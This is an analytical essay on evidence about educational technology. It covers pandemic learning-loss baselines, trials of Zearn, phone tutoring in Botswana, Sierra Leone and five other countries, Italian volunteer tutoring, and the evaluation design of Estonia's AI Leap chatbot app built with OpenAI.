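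The trend from 1990 to 2013 gives another baseline for maths. American pupils gained about two grade levels over that period, or roughly 0.09 a year. If that pace had resumed in 2019, scores would have risen by 0.26 grade levels by 2022.

| What would have happened without the pandemic | Maths effect (grade levels) | Reading effect (grade levels) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay at the 2019 level | −0.49 | −0.31 |
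| The 2016–19 trend continues | −0.52 | −0.10 |
| Maths grows as it did from 1990 to 2013 | about −0.75 | – |

Every row uses the same test scores, but changing the baseline increases the estimated effect on maths by half and cuts the estimated effect on reading by two thirds.

The Education Scorecard's *From Learning Recession to Learning Recovery*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth, traces the decline back to 2013, which makes it even harder to choose a baseline. In reading, the average yearly loss from 2017 to 2019 was as large as the yearly loss from 2019 to 2022, according to Donald (2026), in *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*. If the 2017–19 pace is the baseline, the pandemic's estimated effect on reading is close to zero, compared with −0.10 when the baseline starts in 2016. Some of that difference may arise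 because the 2026 edition leaves out twelve states.

Sean Reardon, the Stanford sociologist whose database underlies the report, told NPR that from the last decade of scores "you wouldn't really know there was a pandemic effect" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID*). He was speaking mainly of reading. The pandemic seems to have sped up the decline in maths, where scores began to recover in 2022. Reading scores kept falling at a similar rate until 2024, according to a passage of the report quoted by Good Morning America. Because this fall continued after schools had reopened, it supports the assumption that the old trend would have continued without the pandemic. But the pandemic may also have left lasting damage, since 23% of students were chronically absent in 2024–25, compared with 15% before it.

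The revision casts doubt on any estimate of the pandemic's total effect and on any recovery plan that treats 2019 scores as normal. It weakens comparisons between districts much less, because a national decline cancels out unless scores were already falling faster in the districts that later stayed online. The checks on earlier years found little sign of that.

### What started the decline in 2013?

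The Scorecard's researchers propose two causes. One is the retreat from test-based accountability. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required intervention in schools that repeatedly missed their test targets, up to and including major restructuring. The Obama administration began issuing waivers in 2011, and 38 states had them in the 2012–13 school year. States then identified far fewer schools as needing improvement. Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist who worked on the report, compared this to "turning off the smoke alarm".

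Some studies credit accountability with part of the gains of the early 2000s, but there is much less evidence that its removal caused the losses. Kane himself says in Schwartz (2026), *The U.S. Is in a ‘Learning Recession.’ Is NCLB’s End to Blame?*, that its role in the decline is harder to determine. Researchers could normally compare states that received waivers early with those that received them late, but so many states received them within a year or two that few were left to compare. The gap between the strongest and weakest students also began to widen in many other countries before the pandemic, which an American law cannot explain.

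The other proposed cause is social media, which spread internationally at about the right time. In 2014–15 about a quarter of American teenagers said they were online almost constantly, and by 2022 nearly half did. Students who spend seven or more hours a day on social media score lower than those who spend one to three. Selection bias could produce that pattern, since students who are struggling or unhappy at school may turn to their phones. The surveys also cover teenagers, while many of the grade 3 to 8 pupils in the Scorecard's results are younger.

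School phone bans come closer to testing whether social media affects achievement. Early results indicate small gains in achievement, along with more disciplinary action, especially against minority students, according to the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New Education Scorecard Finds “U-Shaped Recovery”* (2026). These gains do not settle the question, because a ban during lessons does not restrict social media use at home.

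Social media reached nearly every community within a few years, leaving no comparison group. Its spread also overlapped with the waivers, so national trends alone cannot separate their effects. Mahnken, in *Anatomy of a 'Learning Recession'*, reports that the researchers acknowledge they lack firm causal evidence for either cause. Both are plausible, and social media fits the international pattern better, but nobody has estimated how much of the decline each explains.

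### Why PISA found no clear link with closures

The OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds seem to contradict the American results. When it published the 2022 results, the OECD reported no clear difference in score trends between school systems with short closures, such as Iceland, Sweden and Taiwan, and those with long ones, such as Brazil, Ireland and Jamaica. If a year of remote schooling lowered American pupils' maths scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD, one would expect scores to have fallen most in the countries that closed their schools longest.

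Differences in earlier trends can hide such a pattern. In an invented example, each week of closure lowers scores by 0.5 points. Country A's scores were already falling by 12 points between rounds of tests, and it closed its schools for 5 weeks. Country B's scores had been steady, and it closed its schools for 30 weeks. Scores then fell by 14.5 points in country A and 15 in country B, although closures lowered scores six times as much in country B. Countries also differ in curriculum, income and the quality of their remote lessons. American researchers can partly hold these factors constant by comparing districts in the same commuting zone.

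A comparison of countries also has few cases. If the length of closures explained 4% of the variation in losses, a test at the usual 5% level would almost certainly detect this modest effect among 7,800 districts, but would miss it more often than not among the 80 or so school systems in PISA.

Age and timing may account for some of the rest. Jack and colleagues generally found larger effects in the lower grades, and Goldhaber and colleagues found larger losses in grades 3 to 5 than in grades 6 to 8, while PISA tests only 15-year-olds. Many of those students had also been back in classrooms for a year or more when they took the 2022 tests. The PISA result is good evidence that the length of closures was not the main reason some countries fell further than others. The comparison of neighbouring districts is better evidence on whether remote lessons did harm, because the PISA result is only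 weak evidence that they did not.

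## Learning platforms and phone tutoring during the closures

The district comparisons estimate the overall effect of a year of remote schooling. They cannot show which tools were worth having, because a remote district used video lessons, worksheets, maths apps and messaging platforms all at once. Evidence on single tools comes from companies' records of who was using their products and from a few randomized trials that research teams ran while schools were still shut.

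### What schools and governments bought

American districts used federal relief money to buy dozens of apps and programs, according to Education Next. The article's writer, who was teaching at the time, recalls throwing "everything against the wall to see what would stick". American students now use an average of 48 digital tools a year. Other governments bought devices. Between 2020 and 2022, the Dominican Republic gave 1.5 million devices to students and teachers, Kenya distributed 1.2 million tablets and Peru 1 million, according to Cueto and colleagues. Italy set aside €85 million for tablets that students could borrow, better internet connections and teacher training. Bureaucratic delays kept some of this help from reaching students in time, according to J-PAL's *Improving Educational Outcomes through Online Tutoring during Schools Closures in Italy*.

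Hardly any of this spending seems to have come with a plan for measuring its effect on learning. For the Dominican Republic, Kenya and Peru, Cueto and colleagues cite counts of devices delivered but no outcome studies. Ministries could not deliver a million tablets all at once, so they could have set the order of delivery by lottery at little cost and compared students who received tablets earlier and later. Peru had used a lottery for its laptops, and the 15-month study that found no gain in maths or language had been public for eight years when the country started buying tablets.

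The evidence for American software was little better. More than 6 million elementary school pupils were using the non-profit Zearn's maths platform in 2020, according to Government Technology. By April 2025 the What Works Clearinghouse, the federal service that reviews evidence on teaching products, had reviewed no studies of it. Education Next reports that the few rigorous studies of classroom technology since the pandemic find gains mostly for particular programs. That is little evidence for a market where schools spent $30 billion in 2024.

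### Who logged in and who searched

Zearn supplied one of the most watched numbers of 2020. It gave anonymized data to Opportunity Insights, a group of economists at Harvard and Brown who published a running tracker of the American economy. According to a Zearn press release, the data covered only students who were already using the platform before the closures, a group Government Technology put at about 800,000. This restriction kept schools that rushed to sign up from inflating the series, but it also left out every child whose school had never used Zearn.

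Fay (2020) reported that as soon as schools shut in mid-March, participation and progress fell among pupils from low- and middle-income areas and rose above their earlier level in high-income areas. In the weeks to early May, the number of lessons completed was as much as 29.2% below its January level. By 11 October it was 0.8% above that level, but participation was up 3.9% in high-income ZIP codes and down 10.3% in low-income ones, according to Good Morning America. Pupils are classified by the income of the school's neighbourhood, so a poor child at a school in a rich area counts as high-income.

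Bacher-Hicks, Goodman and Mulhern (2020), in *Inequality in Household Adaptation to Schooling Shocks*, used Google searches, which did not tie them to one product. They picked the ten most popular searches for branded platforms, such as Google Classroom, and the ten most popular general ones, such as "math worksheet". For each list, in each of 210 media markets and each week, they calculated

search intensity = searches for the ten terms ÷ all Google searches

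and compared the spring of 2020 with the same weeks of the four previous years, since these searches normally peak in autumn and vanish in summer. Intensity had roughly doubled nationwide by April. It rose twice as much in areas of above-median income, education and internet access as in the rest. For the school platforms, each extra $10,000 of average household income went with a further 15% increase. The first version of the paper came out in July 2020, when nobody had American test scores to look at.

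Records like these show who is being reached and how quickly a gap opens, and they are more reliable than asking people. In the Italian study described below, 83% of children in the comparison group and 88% of their parents said the child attended online classes regularly, but teachers put the figure at 57%.

Platform and search data are much worse as measures of learning, although people used them that way. Government Technology wrote that the Zearn data showed low-income students "recorded the most learning loss", but the data recorded only lessons completed on one website. A school that replaced Zearn with live video lessons would look the same in the tracker as a school whose pupils had stopped doing maths. Searches are even more ambiguous, because a family that searches for "Google Classroom" every morning to find the login page adds to the count, while a family that has bookmarked the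 page does not. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues found that changes in searches were correlated with changes in pupils' maths progress, so searches do carry some information. But that correlation could arise because a platform teaches well or because keen families happen to use it.

Two trials from the same months show that more educational activity doesn't always lead to more learning. In Botswana, 92% of parents who received maths problems by text message said their child had tried them, but four months later those children did no better than children who had received nothing. In Sierra Leone, phone calls from teachers raised an index of children's educational activity by 0.29 SD but had no effect on test scores.

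### Heavy users of Zearn and a trial of the same product

The usual next step is to link usage to test scores, as researchers have done with Zearn. Zearn recommends that pupils complete three lessons a week at their grade level. Its own analysts matched pupils who met goals like this with similar pupils who had access but did not meet them. Those who met the goals scored 0.33 standard deviations (SD) higher in Texas, 0.40 in Nebraska and 0.27 in Washington, DC. *The Impact of Zearn Math in Virginia* (2026), by the outside research organization WestEd, compared about 7,500 consistent users with matched pupils who used the platform little or not at all. Those completing at least three lessons a week scored 0.34 SD higher.

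In *Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5*, Pane, Doss and colleagues assigned 64 schools in a large Texas district by lottery either to use Zearn alongside normal lessons for two years or to carry on as before. Zearn trained the teachers and held coaching calls with the schools every two weeks. The gain on the state maths test was about 0.08 to 0.10 SD, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 53rd or 54th, and was not statistically significant.

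These results do not strictly contradict each other, since the lottery gives an intention-to-treat effect and the matched studies try to estimate the effect of heavy use. If about a quarter of the pupils in the Zearn schools had met the usage goal and gained 0.33 SD, and the others had gained nothing, the average gain would be near 0.09 SD. The comparison schools also had other maths software, so the trial partly compares Zearn with competing products.

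Still, Pane and colleagues argue persuasively that the matched figures are probably too high. Both groups had the same software, and whatever made one group use it more, such as motivation or a better-organized teacher, would probably have raised its scores anyway. Selection bias would also explain the results of an earlier study they describe, by Morrison and colleagues, in which 15 schools that adopted Zearn did no better than schools that did not, but pupils who spent a lot of time on it scored much higher.

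Even if heavy use works, few pupils may reach that level. Pane and colleagues cite the "5 percent problem", named after the share of students who use such software as much as its makers recommend. Those students tend to be strong already. If 5% of a school's pupils gained 0.33 SD and nobody else gained anything, the school's average would rise by less than 0.02 SD. AI companies hold similar usage records for their chatbots and face the same temptation to compare heavy users with light ones.

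### Phone calls in Botswana

The trials that began during the emergency used much simpler technology. In the days before Botswana closed its schools in March 2020, staff of Youth Impact, a large charity there, collected 7,550 family phone numbers from primary schools. Of these families, 4,550 could be reached and agreed to take part. In *School's Out*, Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng randomly divided them into three equal groups. One received a weekly text message with a few maths problems. Another received the same texts and a weekly call of up to 20 minutes, in which an instructor worked through the problems with the child while a parent listened. The last group received no texts or calls.

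After four months the researchers tested the children by phone. They allowed two minutes a question, to leave less time for relatives to help, and accepted an answer only if the child could explain it. Children who got calls and texts were 0.12 SD ahead of the comparison group. Texts alone had no clear effect. The groups did equally well on a riddle about days of the week, which was meant to detect children who were just trying harder. A test partway through the trial had given estimates of 0.16 to 0.29 SD, so at least some of the early gains faded or had been overestimated.

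The phone tutoring results were out by August 2020, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Phone Tutorials Improve Learning in Botswana and Beyond*. They came as quickly as some of the usage data and included a comparison group.

Angrist and colleagues put the cost of calls and texts at $19 a child, and the paper's abstract says that the gain of 0.12 SD translates into 0.89 SD per $100. But a gain of 0.12 SD for $19 is 0.63 SD per $100. The higher number uses the estimated effect on children who took part in every session, 0.17 SD, although by the last week only 60% of families were answering the calls. The $19 also appears to cover only the calls, which cost $28,775 on top of the texts for roughly 1,500 children. Adding $5 for the texts brings the cost to about $24 a child and the gain to about 0.5 SD per $100. A ministry should budget with this intention-to-treat figure. Phone tutoring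 is still very cheap compared with one well-known American tutoring programme, which gained 0.19 to 0.31 SD for $2,500 a child.

### Five more countries, and one where calls failed

In *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries*, Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda between December 2020 and July 2022, with 16,936 households. Calls and texts together raised maths scores by 0.32 SD on average, at about $11 a child. Texts alone raised them by 0.08 SD, with a clear effect only in Uganda and the Philippines. In Nepal and the Philippines, the researchers also randomly assigned either government teachers or charity staff to make the calls, and the teachers did at least as well. This matters because programmes often stop working when a government takes over from a charity.

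The effect of the calls varied widely by country. The researchers scored children from 0 (no operations) to 4 (can divide). The calls raised scores by 1.19 levels in Uganda. In Nepal, calls from charity staff raised them by 0.13, which could be due to chance. Schooling in Uganda and the Philippines had been disrupted for almost two years, so the comparison children there had very little teaching of any kind. Among Ugandan fourth graders, the share of the comparison group who could divide fell from 17% to 10% during the study. At the end, 48% of the tutored fourth graders could divide.

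Angrist and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the programme itself improved. Callers were meant to match each lesson to the child's level, and did so for 51% of children in Nepal and 82% in Uganda. But the better-run trials were also the later ones, in the countries with the longest closures, and five countries are too few to separate these causes. The one direct test was in Botswana, where the researchers matched problems to each child's level for a randomly chosen group. That group gained 0.076 SD on the main maths measure, and the unmatched group gained 0.070. There was only suggestive evidence that matching helped more with place value and fractions.

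Phone tutoring did not improve maths or language scores in Sierra Leone. In *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 4,399 pupils from 25 government schools to three groups. All three got text reminders about the national radio lessons, and two also got weekly calls from teachers, who followed a script based on the latest broadcast. A third of the children assigned to get calls never listened to educational radio, so many calls covered lessons the child had not heard.

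Crawfurd and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differed from Botswana's: the script, the low engagement, the use of school teachers as callers, and the attempt to reach every enrolled child rather than families who had opted in. Later results from Nepal and the Philippines make the use of teachers a less likely explanation. The script now seems the most likely one, though a separate trial in Kenya also found no benefit in maths from calls that were not tied to radio.

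Nobody knows how long the gains lasted. In the five countries, the researchers tested children a few months after the calls ended, then let the comparison families join the programme, which ended the experiment. That uncertainty is a reason for caution about their headline figure of 3.6 years of high-quality schooling per $100, which also scales up an $11 programme about ninefold.

### Volunteer tutors in Italy

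Italy closed its schools on 5 March 2020. Two weeks later two economists, Michela Carlana and Eliana La Ferrara, started designing an online tutoring programme, and tutoring began in mid-April. Headteachers at 76 middle schools nominated struggling pupils from poorer families. Almost 2,000 university students in Milan volunteered as tutors, but training was the most expensive part of the scheme and the organizers could afford to train only about 530. They therefore assigned tutors by lottery, and 530 of the 1,059 pupils got one. These pupils averaged 17 hours of tutoring over about five weeks, by video call and mostly in maths.

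Carlana and La Ferrara (2024), in *Apart but Connected*, report a gain of 0.24 SD on a maths test that they gave in June. This estimate is weakened by the difference in who took the test, which was 88% of the tutored pupils but only 46% of the others. About half of the tutored test-takers would probably have skipped it without a tutor to keep them involved. The true gain for the rest was about 0.33 SD if these extra pupils were 0.2 SD weaker than the rest, and about 0.14 SD if they were 0.2 SD stronger. The untutored test-takers had better-educated parents than the tutored ones, which points towards the higher figure. Reweighting the data hardly changed the estimate.

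In school records, which have no such gap, tutored pupils' maths grades were 0.11 SD higher and the share failing maths fell from 18% to about 14%. But tutors helped with homework, so the grades partly reflect assisted performance.

In 2022, with schools open again, the researchers repeated the programme with new pupils and another lottery. This time, some pupils shared a tutor with a classmate.

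| | 2020, schools closed | 2022, schools open |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the lottery | 1,059 | 1,137 |
| Took the final test (tutored / not tutored) | 88% / 46% | 95% / 73% |
| Maths test, all tutored pupils | +0.24 SD | +0.16 SD |
| Maths overall, three hours a week of one-to-one tutoring | +0.22 SD | +0.20 SD |
| Aspirations | +0.19 SD | +0.06 SD (could be chance) |
| Psychological well-being | +0.16 SD | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |

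The one-to-one figures come from the journal version, *Apart but Connected* (2025). Children learned about as much maths from tutoring in an ordinary school year as in a lockdown. An effect on how they felt appeared only in the lockdown, when the tutor may have been one of the few people outside the family they talked to.

There is little evidence on whether the gains lasted. The researchers could find national test results from a year later only for pupils who had been in seventh grade. Among these, tutored pupils were 0.08 SD ahead on average, which is compatible with no effect. In the introduction, the researchers highlight a gain of 0.24 SD for pupils who had six hours of tutoring a week, but that group probably had only about 50 pupils, and the result is not significant at the usual 5% level.

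### Was the emergency a fair test?

In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published Mark West's *An ed-tech tragedy?*, which argues that relying on technology during the closures left out enormous numbers of children, widened inequality and gave private companies more influence over schooling. Supporters of educational technology can answer with an argument that Charles Hodges and four colleagues made in the magazine *Educause Review* in March 2020, before most of the evidence existed. They called what schools were doing "emergency remote teaching" and warned against judging planned online courses by it.

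UNESCO's case about who was left out is strong. Fewer than 15% of households in low-income countries have internet access. In Sierra Leone, 5% of households owned a computer and 55% owned a radio, and only about half of the children did any schoolwork while schools were closed. The Zearn and search data show a milder version of this exclusion in the United States. These findings hold regardless of the quality of the teaching.

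The reply has some force on the separate question of whether the technology failed to teach, because the learning losses of 2020 reflect closed schools as well as bad software. But it assumes that planning would have made a large difference, and the evidence for that is modest. Zearn in Texas had trained teachers, regular coaching and two full years, yet the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Peru's laptop program was not an emergency measure either.

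If the closures were an unfair test of the programs that failed, they were also an unfair test of those that succeeded. Uganda's gains were measured by comparing a weekly phone call with almost no schooling, so a ministry that ran the same calls during an ordinary term should expect much smaller gains. The Indian state of Karnataka is now doing this, which may settle whether the gains shrink.

The Italian tutoring programme gives the best support to both critics and defenders of emergency evidence, because Carlana and La Ferrara tested it during the emergency and again afterwards. The maths gains held up, but the finding about devices did not. In 2020, pupils who joined their tutor by smartphone gained almost as much as those with a computer or tablet (0.27 SD against 0.32). In 2022, only pupils with a computer or tablet gained in maths. Pupils were not assigned devices at random, so other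 differences between them may have contributed to the difference in gains, but a government relying on the 2020 results would have concluded that a phone was enough.

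## Estonia's national rollout of an AI learning app

AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian) is a national programme that gives Estonia's upper secondary schools an AI learning app and trains their teachers. From the start, Estonia planned to study students' learning, whereas few of the governments that bought devices or software during the pandemic planned to measure what students learned from them. A foundation runs the programme, and the state and private companies each pay half of the first year's €4 million budget. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into Estonian schools in the 1990s.

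### An app that asks questions first

OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the AI Leap app on ChatGPT. Ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay on the Greek gods for anyone who asks. With the app, the student first has to explain what the essay is for and whether she is short of time, according to a case study by Apolitical, an online network for public servants. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* describes a student who wants to know the chemical properties of metals and first has to say what she already knows about them.

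Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as helping students plan or getting them to explain their reasoning. The developers continuously test the app against these criteria and adjust it where it falls short. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on the conversations.

Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) reported in March that students would get the app on 1 September 2025. Teachers received training and premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts in August, but schools had no legal basis for using AI apps in lessons until the law changed in December. Students got access in late January 2026, which left researchers almost five months less of the first school year to study.

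### How many students used it

Apolitical wrote its case study with the help of AI, so its figures need checking against official ones. The best official source is *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26*, a set of slides by Ivo Visak (2026), who runs AI Leap. The slides give the numbers for May.

| | Apolitical, March 2026 | Visak, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper secondary schools in the programme | All 154 | 154 of 156 |
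| Schools signed up for the student app | Not given | 130 |
| Students offered the app | About 20,000 | 19,674 |
| Student accounts opened | 7,700 | 12,417 |
| Students using it | Just under half of accounts, weekly | 5,705, monthly |
| Teachers' accounts opened | 71% | 75% (ChatGPT only) |

The two sets mostly agree, but two schools stayed out of the programme, and 24 others joined without signing up for the student app. In March, about 3,800 students, or 19% of those eligible, used the app in a given week. In May, 29% of invited students used it at some point in the month. Visak's slides give 45.9% because they count only students who had opened an account, which is still below AI Leap's target of 60%.

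Apolitical's figure of 3,523 teachers active each week in March looks wrong, because only 71% of about 4,900 teachers, or about 3,479, had activated their accounts. Visak counts 2,113 teachers using ChatGPT in a month. Apolitical may have added ChatGPT and Gemini users together and counted some teachers twice.

About 900 students tried the app before its release, and Apolitical describes their reaction as encouraging. But in a spring 2026 survey, students rated it 3.07 out of 5, against a target of 4.2. Its net promoter score, the share of people who would warmly recommend a product minus the share who would not, was −27.5. Only 20% of respondents would warmly recommend the app, which implies that almost half would not. According to Visak, the main complaints were that the app asks too many questions and that "ordinary ChatGPT is better". Only 182 students answered, about 1.5% of account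 holders, so the averages are unreliable. The complaints still show that the app's main competitor is ChatGPT, which is free and gives answers at once.

Use also depended heavily on the school. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on 33 interviews in five upper secondary schools between February and April. It describes the gap between schools as the most surprising finding: in some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. In a University of Tartu master's thesis, Kivi interviewed seven maths teachers, who said that students often used AI to get solutions quickly.

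In the 2026/27 school year, the programme takes in new tenth graders and vocational schools, a planned 38,000 students and 3,000 teachers. Up to 15,000 teachers in basic schools (grades 1 to 9) can get AI tools and training, but their pupils do not get the app. In Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), Visak says basic school pupils use AI on a massive scale. AI Leap's chief operations officer, Laura Kalda, told the Irish committee that the programme was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary pupils. The programme did not set this condition for vocational students.

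### OpenAI's study-mode trial

The closest thing to evidence on this kind of app comes from a trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that OpenAI introduced in 2025. It gives the chatbot extra instructions to guide students with hints and questions. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial with more than 300 college students preparing for microeconomics and neuroscience exams. One group studied with Google Search and YouTube, with AI-generated summaries switched off. Two other groups each used a different version of study mode, in sessions meant to last 40 minutes before each exam. Some students used it for far less time, so OpenAI reports the intention-to-treat effect.

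Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. They also scored slightly higher in neuroscience, but that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI says that technical and onboarding problems cut the time some of them spent studying neuroscience.

OpenAI's announcement does not give the spread of scores needed to convert the 15% into standard deviations (SD). For example, if the comparison group averaged 60 points, the study-mode groups would have averaged 69. That 9-point difference would be 0.6 SD if the SD was 15 points and 0.36 SD if it was 25. Either would be a large effect for 40 minutes of study.

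The neuroscience result is weak evidence that study mode failed there. With about 100 students in the comparison group and 200 using study mode, the standard error is about 0.12 SD before any adjustment for earlier knowledge, so the trial could easily fail to detect a gain of 0.2 SD. The microeconomics estimate is just as imprecise, and a clear result in one of the two subjects could owe a good deal to chance.

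Even a reliable gain would not show that study mode teaches better than ordinary ChatGPT, because no group in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT. Estonia needs that comparison because its students already have the ordinary version. The trial also measured exam scores soon after the study sessions, and OpenAI acknowledges that what matters is whether the gains last.

### What the measurement suite records

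OpenAI's response to that problem is the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, an education research group. The suite has five parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| System instructions | Change how the chatbot teaches, in plain language |
| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in anonymized chats and label features such as error correction |
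| Quality graders | Score each of those moments on whether the student reached her goal and whether the teaching was sound |
| Longitudinal graders | Track the same student's persistence, engagement and planning over months |
| Standardized tests | Measure critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access |

Partners can add exam results, attendance or classroom observations. OpenAI wants to use all this data to track, for instance, how long a student sticks with a hard problem and how well she recalls material from earlier conversations.

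The two sets of graders and the classifiers can only analyse conversations with the chatbot. A student who takes her harder homework to Gemini may seem to have lost interest, and one who uses the app only the evening before a test may seem keen. More importantly, there are no conversations to score for students who don't use the app. Comparing users before and after doesn't isolate the app's effect, because 16-year-olds become more persistent and better at planning over a school year anyway.

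The standardized tests are more useful because students who never open the app can take them too. But OpenAI delivers them through ChatGPT, so researchers would have to give any comparison group some access to ChatGPT. A paper exam would be simpler and would measure what students can do without the tool.

When OpenAI published the suite, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted that it came without long-term results. OpenAI says it is validating the suite in a randomized trial and through studies in Estonia with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18.

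### What does the Estonian trial randomize?

The University of Tartu leads the Estonian study with Stanford and OpenAI. Apolitical calls it a large randomized controlled trial of how and under what conditions the app affects learning. The outcomes include standardized test scores and changes in motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. The researchers also analyse students' chat logs.

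Neither Apolitical nor OpenAI states what the researchers randomize. The rollout does not fit the obvious design, a lottery for access like the one among Peru's rural schools. Visak's slides show that AI Leap had invited 100% of the students it meant to reach, and Apolitical reports that the app became available to all students at the same time. Researchers may have kept a randomly chosen group of schools waiting, but nobody has reported it.

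They could instead have randomized the version of the app. The suite's first part makes it easy to give students different instructions, the study-mode trial compared two versions, and every group would produce chat logs. This design best fits what OpenAI and AI Leap have published, though it remains a guess. It would show which way of questioning students works better, but not whether students learn more with the app than without it, because every group would have the app.

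A third possibility is to randomize encouragement, for example by asking some teachers, chosen at random, to build the app into their lessons. This could estimate an effect of using the app, but only if the encouragement changed how many students used it.

The schools that have not signed up for the student app are a poor substitute for a control group chosen by lottery. There are few of them, and they chose not to take part, so they are hard to compare with the rest, as Catalonia's volunteer schools were. Earlier cohorts are also a poor comparison because they were already using chatbots.

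The size of the study is also unclear. OpenAI has mentioned nearly 20,000 students and later more than 20,000, but Visak's slides list more than 9,000. OpenAI's figures match the number of students offered the app, so the 9,000 are probably the students the researchers follow.

No results on learning had been published by November 2026. Apolitical expected findings later in 2026. Visak's slides schedule interim results for the 2026/27 school year and the main results for 2027/28, when AI Leap also plans to build "validated practices" into the national school system. OpenAI published *Responsible AI in Education* in November, and a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), notes that the report contains no measured learning outcomes.

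The app will have changed by the time the main results appear. For 2026/27, AI Leap plans to make the app's behaviour more flexible and add material from the Estonian curriculum. If the app asks fewer questions, as students wanted, the spring 2026 results will come from a stricter version than the one schools are using.

### From an average effect to an effect on users

Low use would make even a well-designed access trial hard to read. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers had withheld the app from half the schools and found that students who were offered it gained 0.019 SD on average. If 19% of those students used it each week, nobody in the comparison schools had it and it helped only weekly users, then

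effect on users = 0.019 ÷ (0.19 − 0) = 0.10 SD

The trial would be unlikely to detect a gain of 0.10 SD, though a gain of that size would be respectable. With 9,000 students split evenly, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.021 SD. Dividing that by 0.19 gives a standard error of 0.11 SD for the effect on users, so the plausible range would run from about −0.12 to +0.32 SD. Good data on students' earlier scores might halve that range. A lottery among schools instead of students would widen the range, because students in the same school tend to have similar results.

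The calculation also treats the comparison students as if they worked without AI. Apolitical reports that 64% to 90% of Estonian students were using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork. It gives no source for these figures, but Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026) cites a survey from early 2024 in which 90% of upper secondary students had used AI for learning. Most students in the comparison schools would therefore already have a chatbot, and the app would mainly replace one chatbot with another.

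If the app raises a user's scores by 0.10 SD compared with working without AI, and it fully replaces the commercial chatbot for those who had one, then

average effect = 0.19 × (0.10 − share already using a chatbot × effect of that chatbot)

| Share already using a commercial chatbot | Average effect if that chatbot raises scores by 0.08 SD | Average effect if it lowers them by 0.05 SD |
|---|---|---|
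| 0% | 0.019 SD | 0.019 SD |
| 64% | 0.009 SD | 0.025 SD |
| 90% | 0.005 SD | 0.028 SD |

The app is equally good in every cell, but the average effect varies more than fivefold. In the worst case, the effect on users is 0.005 / 0.19, or about 0.03 SD. This is the right number for a minister deciding whether to pay for the app, because the free chatbot will be available either way. But a reader who took it as the effect of AI on learning would conclude that AI hardly matters, when both chatbots help in this example.

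The right-hand column shows the opposite danger. If ordinary chatbots harm learning, the app looks better than it is, because part of its measured benefit comes from keeping students off those chatbots. Separating that benefit from the app's own effect would require a group of students who use no AI. Few students in Estonia now fit that description, and those who do are unlikely to resemble the rest.

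### The developer as evaluator

OpenAI supplies the model, helped to build the app, developed the measurement suite with its academic partners and takes part in the trial. It also intends to use what it learns in its products, according to Stanford SCALE's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*. The result matters to other governments because deployments under Education for Countries, OpenAI's programme for national rollouts, start as research partnerships that use the suite. The first group includes Greece, Kazakhstan and Jordan.

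Involving the developer makes sense because OpenAI runs the servers that hold the conversations and can give different students different versions of the app at almost no cost, which no ministry could do alone. Two universities share the work, and in a May update on Education for Countries, OpenAI (2026) committed to publishing the Estonian findings.

The same update, however, lists "concrete signals of positive impact" from the first countries, such as the more than one million students in Jordan who have used an AI assistant and the nine in ten educators surveyed in Slovakia who reported higher productivity. None of them measures learning. The update also says that ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, "reaches" over 20,000 Estonian students, although only 5,705 used the app in May. Six months later, OpenAI wrote in *Responsible AI in Education* that account activation,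 usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advised governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier cannot veto.

That is good advice, but it is unclear whether Estonia's own trial follows it. A promise to publish is weaker than an agreement that lets the universities publish without asking permission. The announcements also don't say who chose the outcomes, who will analyse the data or whether the researchers have registered a plan, as Engzell and colleagues did before studying the Dutch closures. A registered plan would matter a lot because the suite produces dozens of possible outcomes, and some will improve by chance.

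An independent evaluator cannot make up for a weak comparison, though. WestEd, an outside evaluator, compared heavy with light users of Zearn, as the company had, and its estimate was just as doubtful. The Estonian researchers' choice of what to randomize will probably affect their answer more than OpenAI's involvement will.

### The ethics centre's risk assessment

AI Leap also commissioned the Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu to assess the programme's risks. Margit Sutrop, a professor of practical philosophy, and Katrin Laas-Mikko, an AI ethics specialist, led the work, with experts from the research company Cybernetica and the European Commission's AI Office, among others. The team studied the programme's documents, interviewed key people involved in it and considered the causes and consequences of each risk. AI Leap describes the analysis as independent, which is fair as a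 description of the people who did it, but the foundation paid for the analysis and was its subject.

The assessment identifies 12 risks. Five concern education, including less reliable assessment of students, weaker relationships between teachers and students, and overworked teachers. Three concern society, including the risk that a foreign provider's app passes on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. The other four are data breaches, price rises, service failures and a home-built replacement that is worse and less secure. That last risk makes it harder to escape a foreign provider's prices, failures and values, since the natural way to do so is to build an Estonian app.

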